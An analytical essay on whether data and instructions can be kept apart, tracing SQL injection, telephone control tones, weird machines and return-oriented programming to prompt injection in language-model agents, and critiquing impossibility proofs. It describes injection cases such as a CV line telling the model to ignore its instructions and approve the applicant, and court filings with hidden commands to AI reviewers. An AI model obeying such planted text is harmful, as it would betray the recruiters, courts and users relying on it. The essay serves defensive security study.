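# Whether separating data from instructions is a reliable security property in software built with language models

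## What data, instructions and determinism mean in a computer and in a language model

In computing, an instruction is input that a system carries out, and data is input that a system stores, transforms or reports on without carrying it out. When a bank's software prints a customer's name on a statement, the name is data, so the software should only print it, whatever characters it contains. Separation is the property that input marked as data cannot act as an instruction. Much of computer security depends on this property, because most programs handle text written by strangers, and a stranger whose text runs as an instruction controls part of the program. Engineers also tend to assume that the parts of a system are deterministic, meaning each part gives the same output whenever its input and starting state are the same.

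Language models fit neither assumption well. A language model is a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns probabilities to the next one. It receives the developer's request and a stranger's text in one sequence, usually in the same human language, and its output can differ from one run to the next. Developers now connect such models to email, browsers and other tools to make agents, which are systems that can act over several steps. If an agent reads a stranger's text, it may send a message or delete a file as a result. Engineers disagree about whether this is a new kind of defect or an old one in a new setting. The answer depends partly on where the line between data and instructions lies in an ordinary computer.

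### Instructions and data in one memory

Anley's *The Symbols of Operation* traces concern about the line between data and instructions to Ada Lovelace's 1843 notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed. In that engine, columns of numbers that stood for operations connected only with the operating mechanism and never combined with columns that stood for quantities.

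The modern computer design deliberately stores instructions and data in the same memory. Historians usually trace it to the "First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC", which circulated under John von Neumann's name in 1945. EDVAC's predecessor, ENIAC, was programmed largely with cables and switches. *Reconsidering the Stored-Program Concept* (Haigh, Priestley and Rope, 2014) attributes the change to practical reasons. Von Neumann expected his problems to need a very large memory for data but little for the program, so using one mechanism for both would simplify the machine. He found it "tempting to treat the entire memory as one organ".

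In a stored-program computer, instructions and numbers are both patterns of bits in the same memory. A pattern acts as an instruction when the processor fetches it as the next step of the program, and nothing in the pattern itself marks it as an instruction or a number. CERT.at's *Don't say "Jehova" to an LLM* (2025), an essay from Austria's computer emergency response team, makes the same point about today's memory chips, which store and return bits that the processor interprets.

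In the 1945 design, one of the 32 bits in each word of memory marked the word as program or data. Writing to a data word replaced all of it, while writing to an instruction word replaced only the address field, which gives the place in memory where the instruction acts. A program could therefore change the addresses in its own instructions, which was the only way to end a loop or step through a table, but it could not change an instruction's operation, such as turning a subtraction into a jump. According to Haigh and colleagues, later designs dropped the restriction, including the one from von Neumann's own group. Modern processors have reintroduced something similar, called memory protection, which has its own limits.

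Keeping instructions and data in the same memory is useful because some programs handle other programs as data. A compiler, which translates a programmer's text into machine instructions, has to produce those instructions as output before anything can run them. An interpreter takes another program as input and runs it. The JavaScript edition of *Structure and Interpretation of Computer Programs*, a textbook that Source Academy hosts online, points out that a user who types x * x has written a program, while the interpreter treats the same characters as a string to process by fixed rules. JavaScript also lets a programmer pass in a string containing 5 * 5 and get back 25. So "data" and "instruction" describe how a particular component handles a piece of input. The same text can be data for one component and an instruction for the next, and judging whether a system is safe requires finding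 the component where data starts being treated as instructions.

### A hostile string in a database query

Databases are the clearest example. Most accept commands in SQL, a formal language in which a query might ask for every user with a certain name. A login page, for instance, needs a query that contains whatever the visitor typed as a username. The simplest way to build that query is to join a fixed opening that ends in a quote mark, the username, and a fixed ending, which works for a username such as Robert.

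In Anley's example of SQL injection, the visitor instead enters a "username" that begins with a name, continues with a quote mark and a bracket that close the text value early, and then adds a second command that deletes a table of students. The application joins the pieces as before and sends the result to the database. The database's parser, which splits a query into keywords, values and punctuation, reads the string from left to right. When it reaches the visitor's quote mark, it treats the value as complete and what follows as a command, so the database deletes the table.

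The parser correctly followed the rules of SQL in determining what counted as an instruction. The fault occurred earlier, when the application joined the pieces into one string and discarded their provenance, the record of where each piece came from. A harmless value can also break this kind of query, as the apostrophe does in CERT.at's example of a restaurant called Fred's Pizza. A programmer can "escape" such characters, adding a sign that the apostrophe belongs to the value, but then separation depends on catching every special character everywhere the program builds a query.

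In a parameterised query, the developer writes a placeholder where the username will go, and the application sends the username separately. GitHub's *Thinking beyond SQL injection* (2022) shows this in Java, with a question mark in the query text and another line of code that supplies the value. The *PREPARE* page in the manual for PostgreSQL, a widely used database, describes what happens on the server. The database parses, analyses and rewrites the statement when it receives the command to prepare it, before it has the parameter values. A later command to execute the statement supplies those values, and the database then plans and runs it.

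If a visitor now sends the same hostile string, it arrives after the parser has fixed the structure of the query. The database compares the entire string, including the quote mark and deletion command, with the stored usernames. It presumably finds no match, and the login fails. The parser still determines what is an instruction, but it does so using only the developer's text, before the visitor's text is present.

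The visitor's text still determines which row comes back, and PostgreSQL allows the execution plan to depend on it as well. Separation therefore lets data influence a result but not add or replace a command. It also works only where a placeholder is allowed. GitHub notes that some parts of a query cannot be parameters (a table name is a typical case). OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, cautions in its *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* that stored procedures, which are routines kept in the database, are not always safe. A procedure that receives input as a parameter but then joins it into new query text is open to injection again.

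### A hostile sentence in a CV

In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an essay by David C, one of its technical directors. The essay describes a system for recruiters that asks a language model to score whether a CV meets a job's requirements, and then supplies the CV. One candidate has hidden a line in the CV that tells the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the application. Following the text through the system helps show which component determines whether that line is data or an instruction.

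The application first assembles the input, which usually includes standing directions from the developer, the recruiter's request, the CV, and perhaps results from a tool. A tokeniser converts all of it into tokens, each with a number from a fixed vocabulary. Between the parts, the application inserts role tags, which label text as coming from the developer, the user, a tool or the model itself. These tags are normally reserved tokens, and a well-built application prevents a candidate from producing one by typing lookalike text. Up to this point, conventional code handles the input and can identify exactly which tokens came from the CV.

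Then the parts go into the model as one sequence. *Agentic AI and Security* (2025), a guide that began as an internal article for engineers at the firm Liberis, describes a conversation with a model as a single growing document to which the user adds text, the model adds a continuation, and an agent adds whatever its tools return. An application may wrap that returned text in a note that it is for information only, but the guide warns that nothing guarantees the note will work. Similarly, the application can guarantee that a role tag is there, but the tag's effect on the output depends on what the model learned in training.

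From the whole sequence the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula turns the scores into probabilities. If token i has score z_i, its probability is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over all tokens and T is the temperature, a setting that the developer can usually choose. Sampling software picks one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the sequence, and the calculation starts again. Suppose, with invented numbers, that only two tokens are in play, "reject" with a score of 2 and "approve" with a score of 1. At temperature 1 the probabilities are about 73% and 27%. At temperature 0.5 they are 88% and 12%, so a lower temperature favours the leader. At a temperature of zero, where the formula would divide by zero, the software simply takes the token with the highest score.

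This calculation includes the hidden line in the CV. If the line raises the score of "approve" from 1 to 3, approval becomes the more likely outcome, at 73%. If it raises the score only slightly, the attack will mostly fail. The application labelled the line as part of a CV, and no parser classified it as a command. The model's trained weights turned the whole sequence into scores, and only the output shows whether the line worked as an instruction.

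A better label might not solve the problem, because the CV is supposed to affect the score. Ten years of relevant experience should raise it, and a sentence demanding a high score should not. Both are ordinary English in the same document, and no grammar distinguishes them the way SQL distinguishes a quote mark from a letter. People can also mistake data for instructions. CERT.at describes a chief executive who forwarded a phishing email to a secretary with a vague request to handle it. The executive wanted someone to check whether the email was genuine, but the secretary took the request to mean doing what the email demanded.

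### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

The CV is a case of prompt injection, an attack in which text from an untrusted source makes a model act against what its developer or user asked. David C dates the term to 2022 and emphasizes that developers make the attack possible by combining their own instructions with untrusted content in one prompt, then treating the response as if a firm boundary separated the two. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types into the system, as when a customer persuades a shop's chatbot to break the shop's rules. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker has no access to the system and leaves text where the system will later pick it up, such as in a CV, a web page or an email. The indirect form worries builders of agents more, because the victim did nothing except ask for help with a document.

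The damage depends on what the model's output can trigger. A system that only returns a score can return a wrong one, but a system that can also write to the personnel database or send invitations has a further problem. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when someone who lacks its privileges gets it to use them on their behalf. In the standard example, a compiler has permission to write to a company's billing file, and a user without that permission tells the compiler to save its output there. The compiler overwrites the bills because it uses its own permission to carry out the user's request. Data and instructions stay separate throughout, since the compiler never runs the file name as an instruction. David C thinks the confused deputy is a better comparison for prompt injection than SQL injection is.

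A model by itself produces only text. In an agent, as Anley explains, a conventional program receives that text, interprets parts of it as requests to call a tool, and makes the calls. The model's output is data for the model's own machinery and an instruction for this program. Because the program is ordinary code, a developer can write a rule in it that refuses certain calls whatever the model has produced.

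### Determinism, predictability and correctness

Complaints that language models are "non-deterministic" often run together three different properties.

Determinism is the narrowest of the three terms and means only that the same input always produces the same output. A model whose software always takes the highest-scoring token is deterministic in principle, though in practice its output can still vary because of the hardware and how a provider groups requests. With the invented scores above, this setting would make the recruiter's system always reject the honest CV and approve the doctored one.

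Predictability means that someone can tell what a system will do before it runs. Deterministic programs are not always predictable, and an exercise in Source Academy's textbook leads the reader through the classic proof. Suppose a function could determine, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop. A programmer could then write a new program that takes any program as input, uses the function to check whether that program stops when given itself as input, and does the opposite, running forever if the answer is "stops" and stopping if the answer is "runs forever". When the new program is given itself as input, either answer is wrong, so the function cannot exist, even though everything in the argument is deterministic. Conversely, a system that isn't deterministic can be partly predictable. A model's score may vary from run to run, but if the surrounding code discards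 anything except a whole number from 1 to 10, the recruiter knows the range of any result in advance.

Correctness on every input is the strongest of the three, and the one an attacker tests. It requires the system to meet its specification for every possible input, including inputs that nobody would send by accident. The login page that joins text is deterministic, and anyone who knows SQL can predict its behaviour, but it handles a small set of strings incorrectly, and an attacker needs only one of them.

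The Morris worm of 1988 broke into machines by sending a Unix service a request longer than the space the program had reserved for it. The excess overwrote the stored address where the processor would continue, so the processor ran instructions the worm had placed in the request. Anley counts 4,119 buffer overflows and related memory errors among the 40,303 vulnerabilities recorded for 2024 in the CVE list, a public register of known flaws. Repeatable behaviour did not prevent these errors. If anything, it helps attackers, because they can test an attack on a private copy of the program first.

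### Four views and where they part

Writers who accept most of these facts still draw different conclusions from them, and their answers fall into four views:

- Language models lack a boundary between data and instructions that conventional software can enforce, so prompt injection may never have a complete fix of the kind that SQL injection has.
- The boundary was always an idealisation, a description that is not exactly true of the real device but that engineers rely on under stated conditions, and language models strain it further without being the first to break it.
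- The boundary should stand outside the model, in ordinary code that limits what the model's output can set off.
- Agents need judgement of context more than they need separation, because whether to act on a sentence in an email depends on who sent it, to whom and for what purpose.

A person can hold more than one of these positions. David C argues for the first and recommends much of the third. People disagree more sharply about whether training, or a change in how models are built, can make a model keep data and instructions apart, and whether the result would hold once attackers adapt to it. They also disagree about whether security needs deterministic components or only a low, well-measured failure rate. Another question is which jobs still justify building on a model that follows instructions if some risk remains whatever the developer does.

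## The view that language models lack a boundary that conventional software can enforce

David C's essay for the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) starts from the point that parameterised queries remove SQL injection at its source. SQL injection, cross-site scripting (in which an attacker's text runs as code in another visitor's browser) and buffer overflows all exploit systems that handle data and instructions differently, and engineers can fix each one by enforcing that difference.

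A language model has no mechanism for enforcing a boundary between data and instructions, since it only calculates the next token from any text it receives. A developer therefore has nowhere to put the equivalent of a parameterised query.

David C sorts current research on defences into detectors that look for injection attempts, training that teaches a model to rank instructions above anything in the data, and formatting that marks which text is data. In his view, all three try to add a distinction between data and instructions to a technology that does not make one. He still says that marking external text can make attacks harder. He is warier of lists of forbidden phrases, because an attacker can reword a request in endless ways.

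Courts have already seen attacks like the one in David C.'s CV example. Smith (2026), in *Mitigating The Risks Of Prompt Injection*, describes a Brazilian petition in which lawyers told the court's AI system to contest the petition only superficially. The system flagged the line and blocked it. In Connecticut, a man representing himself hid white text in his filings that told any AI reviewer to agree with him, and he lost his electronic filing privileges when the text was discovered. The Brazilian case is weak evidence against David C. because the injection could hardly have been easier to detect: the lawyers wrote a blunt command in capital letters and addressed it to artificial intelligence.

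David C's comparison with the confused deputy also explains why he expects no complete fix. A programmer can fix the compiler that overwrites the billing file by having it check the user's permissions before it writes to a file the user named. This works because the compiler can identify which file name came from the user. When a model produces a request to call a tool, it computes the request from the whole sequence, and nothing in the request reliably identifies whose wishes it reflects. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. Developers can make an attack less likely and limit the harm it does, but some risk remains, and he tells buyers to beware of any product that claims to stop prompt injection.

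One rule he finds attractive for limiting the harm is that a model reading someone's text should hold only that person's privileges. According to The Record, the rule's author acknowledged that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

The NCSC had taken much the same position in an earlier post, which Infosecurity Magazine covered in *NCSC Issues Cyber Warning Over AI Chatbots*. The agency cited research suggesting that language models inherently cannot tell an instruction from the data supplied with it. It gave the example of an attacker reprogramming a bank's assistant to send a customer's money to the attacker's account.

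### The rise and decline of SQL injection

Security researchers first described SQL injection in the 1990s. David C says attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites relied on SQL but few of them were protected. A decade of break-ins and leaked data pushed developers towards safer defaults and better methods, and he says SQL injection is now rare in websites. He gives no counts for the peak or the decline.

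In this sketch, attacks rose as the technology spread and fell as the fix spread. Developers are now putting generative AI into most applications, which repeats the first half of the pattern, but attacks can fall in the same way only if developers have a fix to adopt. In a news release that the trade body ADS reposted as *NCSC warns mistaking AI vulnerability could lead to large-scale breaches*, the NCSC warns of data breaches exceeding those that SQL injection caused in the 2010s.

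A website's owner could also confirm that the fix was in place by checking that each query used placeholders for outside text. The builder of an agent has no comparable check, even after adding every defence on David C's list.

### Control tones on the telephone's voice channel

Telephone engineers once had to separate control from data in a system already in use. In *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024), the computer security writer Bruce Schneier describes how AT&T in the 1960s sent the commands for its telephone switches along the same path as callers' voices. Anyone who played a 2,600 Hz tone into a pay phone could make free calls, and a phone hacker named John Draper noticed that a plastic whistle from a cereal box made the right sound. Other people imitated the tones that signalled a dropped coin or those of repair equipment.

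AT&T could change the tones, complicate them or try to keep them secret. Each change stopped particular tricks, but callers could still send any sound over the channel that controlled the switch. This type of fraud ended with Signaling System 7, which became a standard in the 1980s and carried control commands on a separate channel, so whistling into the phone no longer affected the switch.

Schneier thinks language models are where the telephone network was before the telephone company moved its commands off the voice line, with an infinite number of possible attacks and no way to block them all at once. He also explains why the same remedy doesn't work for language models. A switch could connect callers without processing what they said, so moving the commands elsewhere didn't affect the conversation, but a model that scores CVs has to let the CV change its output. Schneier says that data's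 influence on a model's behaviour is one of the features that make these models so powerful, and that it also enables prompt injection.

This concession makes the goal harder to state. If data must affect the output, the goal can't be to keep the two channels completely separate. The recruiter wants the CV to change the score without changing the task, which is much harder to specify than a separate channel. Schneier still expects that some researcher will eventually work out how to separate data from instructions.

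He keeps the same qualification in later statements written with Barath Raghavan. In a passage reproduced on Simon Willison's Weblog (2025), they write that prompt injection "might be unsolvable in today's LLMs", because nothing marks a token's privileges. They add that attackers can imitate delimiters and claim priority in an instruction hierarchy, and that adding a second model doubles the attack surface. The Berkman Klein Center's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* quotes them as saying that resistance "requires fundamental advances in AI science", which implies that they don't think it impossible.

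Many security specialists agree that language models lack an enforceable boundary between data and instructions. The August 2026 edition of OWASP's list of risks for language-model applications, cited in the survey *SoK* (2026), still ranks prompt injection first. Ariel Fogel, an OWASP contributor, called it an unsolved architectural problem in a talk reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026). The Center for Internet Security found that training helps but does not protect enough by itself, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use* (2026). These specialists mostly reason from the same fact, that the model receives one sequence with no enforced boundary inside it, so their agreement is weaker evidence than their number suggests, and a proof would be stronger.

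### The inseparability theorem

In *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (June 2026), three independent researchers, Pant, Lohani and Kumar, claim to prove that prompt injection cannot be perfectly prevented inside models of the current kind. The paper lists no journal or conference, and searches up to early October 2026 found no review, acceptance or published reply. The only citation found was one sentence by Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah, in *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?* (2026), who add that the result holds "under its adversarial assumptions". With so little outside scrutiny, readers have to judge the theorem by checking the proof itself.

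Pant and colleagues begin by defining the property they want. Let s be the developer's trusted text, u the untrusted text, and Y(s‖u) the probabilities that the model gives to its possible actions after reading s followed by u. The symbol Π keeps only the actions that matter for control, such as refusing a request, authorising a tool or writing to memory. A model has semantic-faithful control if, for every s and every two untrusted texts u and u′ with the same meaning,

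Π Y(s‖u) = Π Y(s‖u′)

Suppose two CVs have the same content, but one ends in a string of meaningless characters. The model must send an interview invitation with exactly the same probability for both, because the decision may depend on a CV's content but not on its encoding.

The next part of the proof concerns provenance. Imagine a guesser who sees one of the model's internal vectors and must say whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, when the two are equally common. The best strategy is to name whichever source produces that vector more often. The error rate of this strategy is

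P = ½(1 − TV)

where TV is the total variation distance between the two sources. TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that the sources give to any one set of outcomes. It is 0 if the sources are identical and 1 if they have no outcome in common. At TV = 0 the guesser does no better than a coin toss. At TV = 0.98 the error is ½ × 0.02, or 1%, and it reaches zero only at TV = 1.

The sources certainly overlap for a single token without context, because the model looks up "the" in the same table whoever wrote it. Pant and colleagues compared public collections of system prompts, a developer's standing directions to a model, with 50,000 user messages. Between 61.5% and 82.3% of the distinct tokens in the system prompts also appeared in the messages, depending on the tokeniser. The two sets shared 0.517 to 0.547 of their total probability. This shared portion equals 1 minus the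 total variation distance (TV), so the best guess about the origin of one isolated token would be wrong about 26% or 27% of the time.

The proof then follows untrusted text through attention, the operation by which a model combines information from different positions in its input. Take a position c whose internal state affects a control decision. Attention gives it the sum

h_c = Σ_{j in T} a_cj W h_j + Σ_{j in U} a_cj W h_j

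where T is the set of trusted positions, U is the set of untrusted ones, h_j is the vector at position j, W is a learned matrix, and a_cj is the weight that c gives to j. As *Origin Is All You Need* (2026) points out, the standard score behind these weights depends on the content of the two positions and has no term for where either came from. If the weights on U add up to more than zero, the CV enters the calculation behind the decision to send an invitation. If they add up to zero at every such position, the decision cannot take the CV into account at all.

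The last part of the argument is that training covers a finite number of inputs, while people can write the same CV in endless ways, by rewording it, translating it, replacing letters with lookalikes or adding meaningless characters. Nothing in the architecture forces the model to treat a new version like one it has seen, so correct behaviour in training doesn't guarantee correct behaviour on a new version. Pant and colleagues cite Zou and colleagues (2023), who found suffixes with no evident meaning that turned refusals into compliance on several models. Pant and colleagues conclude that no mechanism working solely inside the shared computation can guarantee semantic-faithful control.

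### Where the proof is weak

Semantic-faithful control is a different property from separation. Pant and colleagues treat two inputs as equivalent only if they differ just in encoding. The hidden line in the recruiter's CV adds meaning, so the honest CV and the doctored one are not equivalent. A model that obeyed the hidden line every time, however the candidate encoded it, would therefore pass the test. They could widen the definition so that a demand for approval counts as irrelevant to the task, but someone would then have to decide which content is relevant for every application, and developers have no general rule for that.

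The definition also rules out differences too small to be of much use to an attacker. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that a standard language model almost surely ends up in a different internal state for each prompt. Two CVs that differ by a comma would then usually get slightly different probabilities of an invitation, perhaps 73.00% and 73.01%. This difference violates semantic-faithful control, but the candidate gains nothing from it.

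The argument has a more serious gap in how it treats context. The same token can appear in trusted and untrusted text, but a model's output depends on internal states that also reflect all the preceding text. Pant and colleagues assume that these states overlap too, on the grounds that a model with completely separate states could not process user text in the same space as instructions. That doesn't follow, since two groups of points can lie in one space and go through the same later calculations without ever coinciding.

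The result of Nikolaou and colleagues points the other way, although they don't draw this conclusion themselves. If an attacker cannot produce the role tags, a sequence with a given sentence in the developer's part always differs from one with that sentence in the CV, so the two almost surely lead to different states. TV would then be 1, and someone could in principle recover the sentence's origin from the state without error. Pant and colleagues anticipate this objection by arguing that an attacker can forge role tags. But according to Zhan, Song and colleagues, in *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (2026), whether a forged marker becomes a real one depends on the tokeniser on the defender's server. Recovering the origin this way might need more numerical precision than real hardware keeps. Even if the state contains the origin, the model may not act on it. Schneier on Security's *Interesting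 Paper Exploring Prompt Injection* (2026) summarises research in which models judged roles by the style of the text as well as by the tags.

Pant and colleagues tried to support the assumption with measurements on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model. They took 300 sequences from each source and found distances between 0.61 and 0.91 across the layers, which they read as substantial overlap. However, they used maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares averages of smooth functions over the two sources and can be small even when the sources never overlap. If one source produces only even numbers up to 1,000 and the other only odd ones, their MMD is close to zero while their total variation distance is 1. The two sources also differed in subject and style, so even a suitable distance would not have isolated the effect of origin.

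The proof then goes wrong in its final step. Good behaviour on a finite set of training examples does not guarantee good behaviour elsewhere, but Pant and colleagues infer from this that the model does fail on some untested version. Someone who checks a calculator on a thousand sums has no guarantee about the next sum, but it doesn't follow that the calculator will get one wrong. The argument shows at most that training alone cannot certify the property, which is true of any program that people have only tested. David C's more cautious claim, that developers may never fully mitigate prompt injection, does not depend on the theorem, so this error does not affect it.

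The behavioural experiment by Pant and colleagues doesn't fill the gap either. They gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct the system prompt of a financial service and tried five known attack techniques. Both models refused all five. The attacks changed the length and framing of some answers, but Pant and colleagues acknowledge that such changes are not violations under their strict definition. The suffixes from 2023 are better evidence that trained refusals can fail.

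### Perfect prevention and low failure rates

Even a sound proof would rule out only perfect prevention, as Pant and colleagues say. The formula doesn't limit how close to 1 training could push TV, and the 1% in the worked case is the error rate for guessing a text's origin, not the success rate of attacks. An attacker would also choose text that resembles trusted text, which would raise the error. Pant and colleagues expect the error to grow with the attacker's effort but say they haven't proved it.

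Panthi and colleagues tested 20 models without an attacker. They asked each model to edit a pasted text followed by a casual remark from the user, and counted how often the remark appeared in the edited text. With only a line break before the remark, Claude Opus 4.8 included it in 19.0% of cases. Markers around the pasted text reduced this to 2.0%, and adding an instruction to leave out anything beyond the markers reduced it to zero in 300 cases. Mistral Small 3.2 still failed in 12.0% of cases with both. Zero failures in 300 independent trials would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%, and the remarks were harmless, so the result doesn't carry over to a determined attacker. It does show why the claim that models offer no guarantee and the claim that they often fail need separate evidence.

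Another impossibility result has similar limits. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues had already published it in April 2026, in *The Defense Trilemma*, although Pant and colleagues believe that theirs is the first theorem of this kind about prompt injection. The earlier paper proves that a wrapper, which rewrites a prompt before the model receives it, cannot do all three of the following: give similar prompts similar rewrites (continuity), leave every safe prompt unchanged, and make every output safe. For example, if prompts lie along a line with danger scores from 0 to 10, and those below 5 are safe, the wrapper leaves the prompts at 4.9, 4.99 and 4.999 unchanged. Continuity then forces it to leave the prompt at 5 unchanged too, and 5 is not below the threshold.

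Bhatt and colleagues checked their proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematics, so their logic is more reliable than that of Pant and colleagues. Their conclusion is modest, however, because a prompt exactly at the threshold poses little threat, and a larger unsafe region follows only if the danger score rises steeply enough nearby. The theorem does not apply to a filter that rejects some prompts outright, because such a filter is not continuous. Bhatt and colleagues also exempt training and changes to the model's architecture.

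Pant and colleagues include training in their claim but exempt several designs that enforce separation. One processes trusted and untrusted text in separate encoders. Another uses typed attention, in which fixed rules stop untrusted positions from reaching the calculations behind control decisions. A third attaches an unforgeable mark of origin to each token. They also exempt systems in which a policy engine, a program outside the model, decides whether a tool call goes ahead. In the recruiter's case, the hidden line could still distort the score, but the theorem doesn't apply to invitations if ordinary code decides who receives them and ignores the model's output. David C likewise tells designers to rely on deterministic safeguards that constrain what the system can do.

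## The view that the boundary was always an idealisation

David C's argument depends on engineers being able to enforce a boundary between data and instructions in ordinary software but not in language models. Some writers doubt the claim about ordinary software. They think the boundary there was always an idealisation that holds only under certain conditions, and that attackers have spent decades finding out where those conditions fail.

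The essay *Deconstructing the Instruction-Data Dichotomy* takes this view furthest. It makes the familiar points about compilers and unmarked bytes, adds that a table of settings can control a program as much as its code does, and concludes that the boundary is false. That doesn't follow, because a distinction can depend on context and still be real. Whether a piece of paper counts as a vote depends on where and when someone puts it in a box, but election officials can still tell votes from waste paper. Researchers who study how programs lose this kind of context offer a more useful version of the view.

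### Every input as a program for its parser

Len Sassaman, Meredith Patterson, Sergey Bratus and colleagues developed language-theoretic security, or LangSec, a school of computer security that concentrates on parsers. In *Beyond Planted Bugs in "Trusting Trust"*, Bratus, Darley and colleagues (2014) argue that every input is a program for the code that reads it, because the input determines which steps that code takes.

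A form field that accepts a four-digit year needs a parser with six states, one for each number of digits read so far (from none to four) and one for rejection. When a visitor types 1987, each digit moves the parser to its next state, and a letter would move it to rejection. The visitor's text determines the parser's path roughly as a program determines a processor's. But the visitor can only put the parser into those six states, all of which the programmer planned.

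"Program" here has a much broader meaning than "instruction" has had so far. Bratus and colleagues call inputs like the year field quite manageable. They worry about how much computation an input can set off, which grows as the format gets more complex and the code that reads it gets messier. They single out formats in which several length fields have to agree. If the parser doesn't check this, later code may use the wrong length and write outside the memory it reserved.

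Some formats are Turing-complete, meaning that an input can express any computation. *Surprisingly Turing-Complete*, a running catalogue of such cases, includes the image format SVG. An SVG file can encode Rule 110, a simple rule for updating a row of cells that can carry out any computation. Bratus and colleagues give a less visible example. Linux programs include tables that tell the system how to adjust the program's code as it loads, and a well-formed set of these tables can also express any computation. Because of the halting problem, no scanner can work out in advance what every such table will do.

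LangSec's remedy is to keep input languages simple. The simplest useful class is the regular languages, such as the one for the year field, which a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise. If the data needs nesting, like brackets inside brackets, Bratus and colleagues would allow deterministic context-free languages, but nothing more complex. A developer can generate parsers for both classes from a written grammar and has a realistic chance of proving that they work. In the call for papers for its May 2026 workshop, LangSec (2026) describes unnecessary complexity as "computational power given to the attacker".

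LangSec holds that engineers can create a real boundary between data and instructions by restricting what an input can make a program do, but often fail to because they accept formats too complex to reason about.

### Weird machines

LangSec researchers say an attacker is programming a "weird machine" when bugs or forgotten features let the attacker's input make a program perform computations that nobody planned. They used the phrase loosely for years before Dullien's *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* formally defined it.

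He begins with the machine that the developer meant to build, which has a finite set of states and rules for moving between them. The actual program imitates this machine on a general-purpose processor, and the processor and its memory can be in far more states than the intended machine has. Dullien divides them into three groups that don't overlap:

Q_cpu = Q_sane ∪ Q_trans ∪ Q_weird

A sane state represents a state of the intended machine. A transitory state occurs briefly between two sane states and always leads to the second, whatever the attacker sends. Every other state is a weird state, which has no meaning in the developer's design. A program that enters a weird state keeps applying its normal operations to memory that no longer has the meaning those operations depend on. The result is a computing device called the weird machine, and the attacker's further inputs are its instructions.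 An exploit is a program for this device that breaks one of the intended machine's security properties.

Dullien's example is a small server that stores up to 5,000 pairs of a password and a secret, both 32-bit numbers. When someone sends a new password with a secret, the server stores the pair. When someone sends a password it already holds, it prints the matching secret and deletes the pair. The security property is that an attacker who doesn't know the password can do no better than guess, so after n messages the chance of having obtained another person's secret is at most n / 2^32.

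Dullien then gives the attacker an unrealistically strong power. The attacker may stop the server once, at any moment, and flip one bit of memory anywhere except in seven cells that stand for the processor's registers.

One version of the server keeps its pairs in a linked list, where each record has three cells, for the password, the secret and the address of the next record. The attacker stores a few pairs so that one of their records sits directly before the victim's, then flips the bit that increases the address of that record by one. The server now starts reading the record one cell too late, so it reads the attacker's secret as a password, the address after it as a secret, and the victim's password as the address of the next record.

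The attacker chose that secret and so can send it as a password. The server prints the address and deletes what it treats as the record, which overwrites the victim's password with an address from the server's list of free space (12 in Dullien's run). The attacker then sends 12 as a password and receives the victim's secret.

After the bit flip, the server only ran its own code in its normal order. This is also why Dullien doesn't define exploits by Turing-completeness, although other researchers often do. The attack needed only a few steps, while an SVG file that computes something inside its own picture may harm nobody. An exploit can also make use of Turing-completeness. The compression operations of the JBIG2 image format are enough to build a small virtual computer, and according to *Surprisingly Turing-Complete*, attackers used such a computer together with a memory overflow to hack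 dissidents.

### From injected code to corrupted values

Attacks on real programs developed in a similar direction, from running foreign code towards changing a few values. The Morris worm ran foreign code. It used a buffer overflow to replace the return address, where the processor continues after a function finishes, with one that led to the worm's own instructions. The return address is stored on the stack, a region of memory that also holds a running function's temporary values and the space reserved for the input.

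Shacham (2007), in *The Geometry of Innocent Flesh on the Bone*, divides the attack into two tasks, diverting the processor from its normal path and giving it something harmful to run. A defence called W^X deals with the second task by ensuring that no memory location is both writable and executable. AMD and Intel added a marker to their processors that makes this rule easier to implement, and systems including OpenBSD and Windows adopted W^X. It stops injected code from running, but an attacker can still overflow the space and replace the return address with the address of code that the program already contains.

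Attackers turned to that existing code. Nearly every Unix program loads the standard C library, so attackers pointed the return address at a useful function there. Defenders considered this a weaker attack because the attacker could only call one function after another, without loops or decisions, and the library's maintainers could remove the most dangerous functions.

Shacham showed that neither limit held. His technique, return-oriented programming, calls no functions. It uses fragments of two or three instructions that end in a return instruction. The attacker fills the stack with a list of addresses, and each fragment's return sends the processor to the next address on the list. W^X treats the stack as data, but the list works as a program with the fragments as its instructions.

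Removing these fragments is difficult because the compiler created many of them unintentionally. Instructions on the common x86 processors vary in length, and Shacham compares them to English without spaces, where a reader can find "dress" inside "address" and "head" inside "the address". In one case from the C library, two ordinary instructions turn into four different ones, ending in a return, if the processor starts reading one byte late. Shacham's search tool found thousands of usable fragments in one version of the library. A small selection was enough to read and write memory, do arithmetic, branch on conditions and call the operating system. He conjectured that any sufficiently large body of x86 code would contain enough such fragments. The later full paper, *Return-Oriented Programming*, extends the technique to SPARC, a very different processor design.

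W^X worked as designed here, since none of the attacker's bytes ran as machine code. But its users had assumed it would stop an attacker from controlling the program, when it only stops the attacker's bytes from running.

The next major defence was control-flow integrity, which checks that each jump or return goes to a destination the program's design allows. A perfect version would prevent an attacker from sending the processor to an arbitrary fragment of code. But the attacker may still be able to change values, and the program will use those values to make its permitted decisions.

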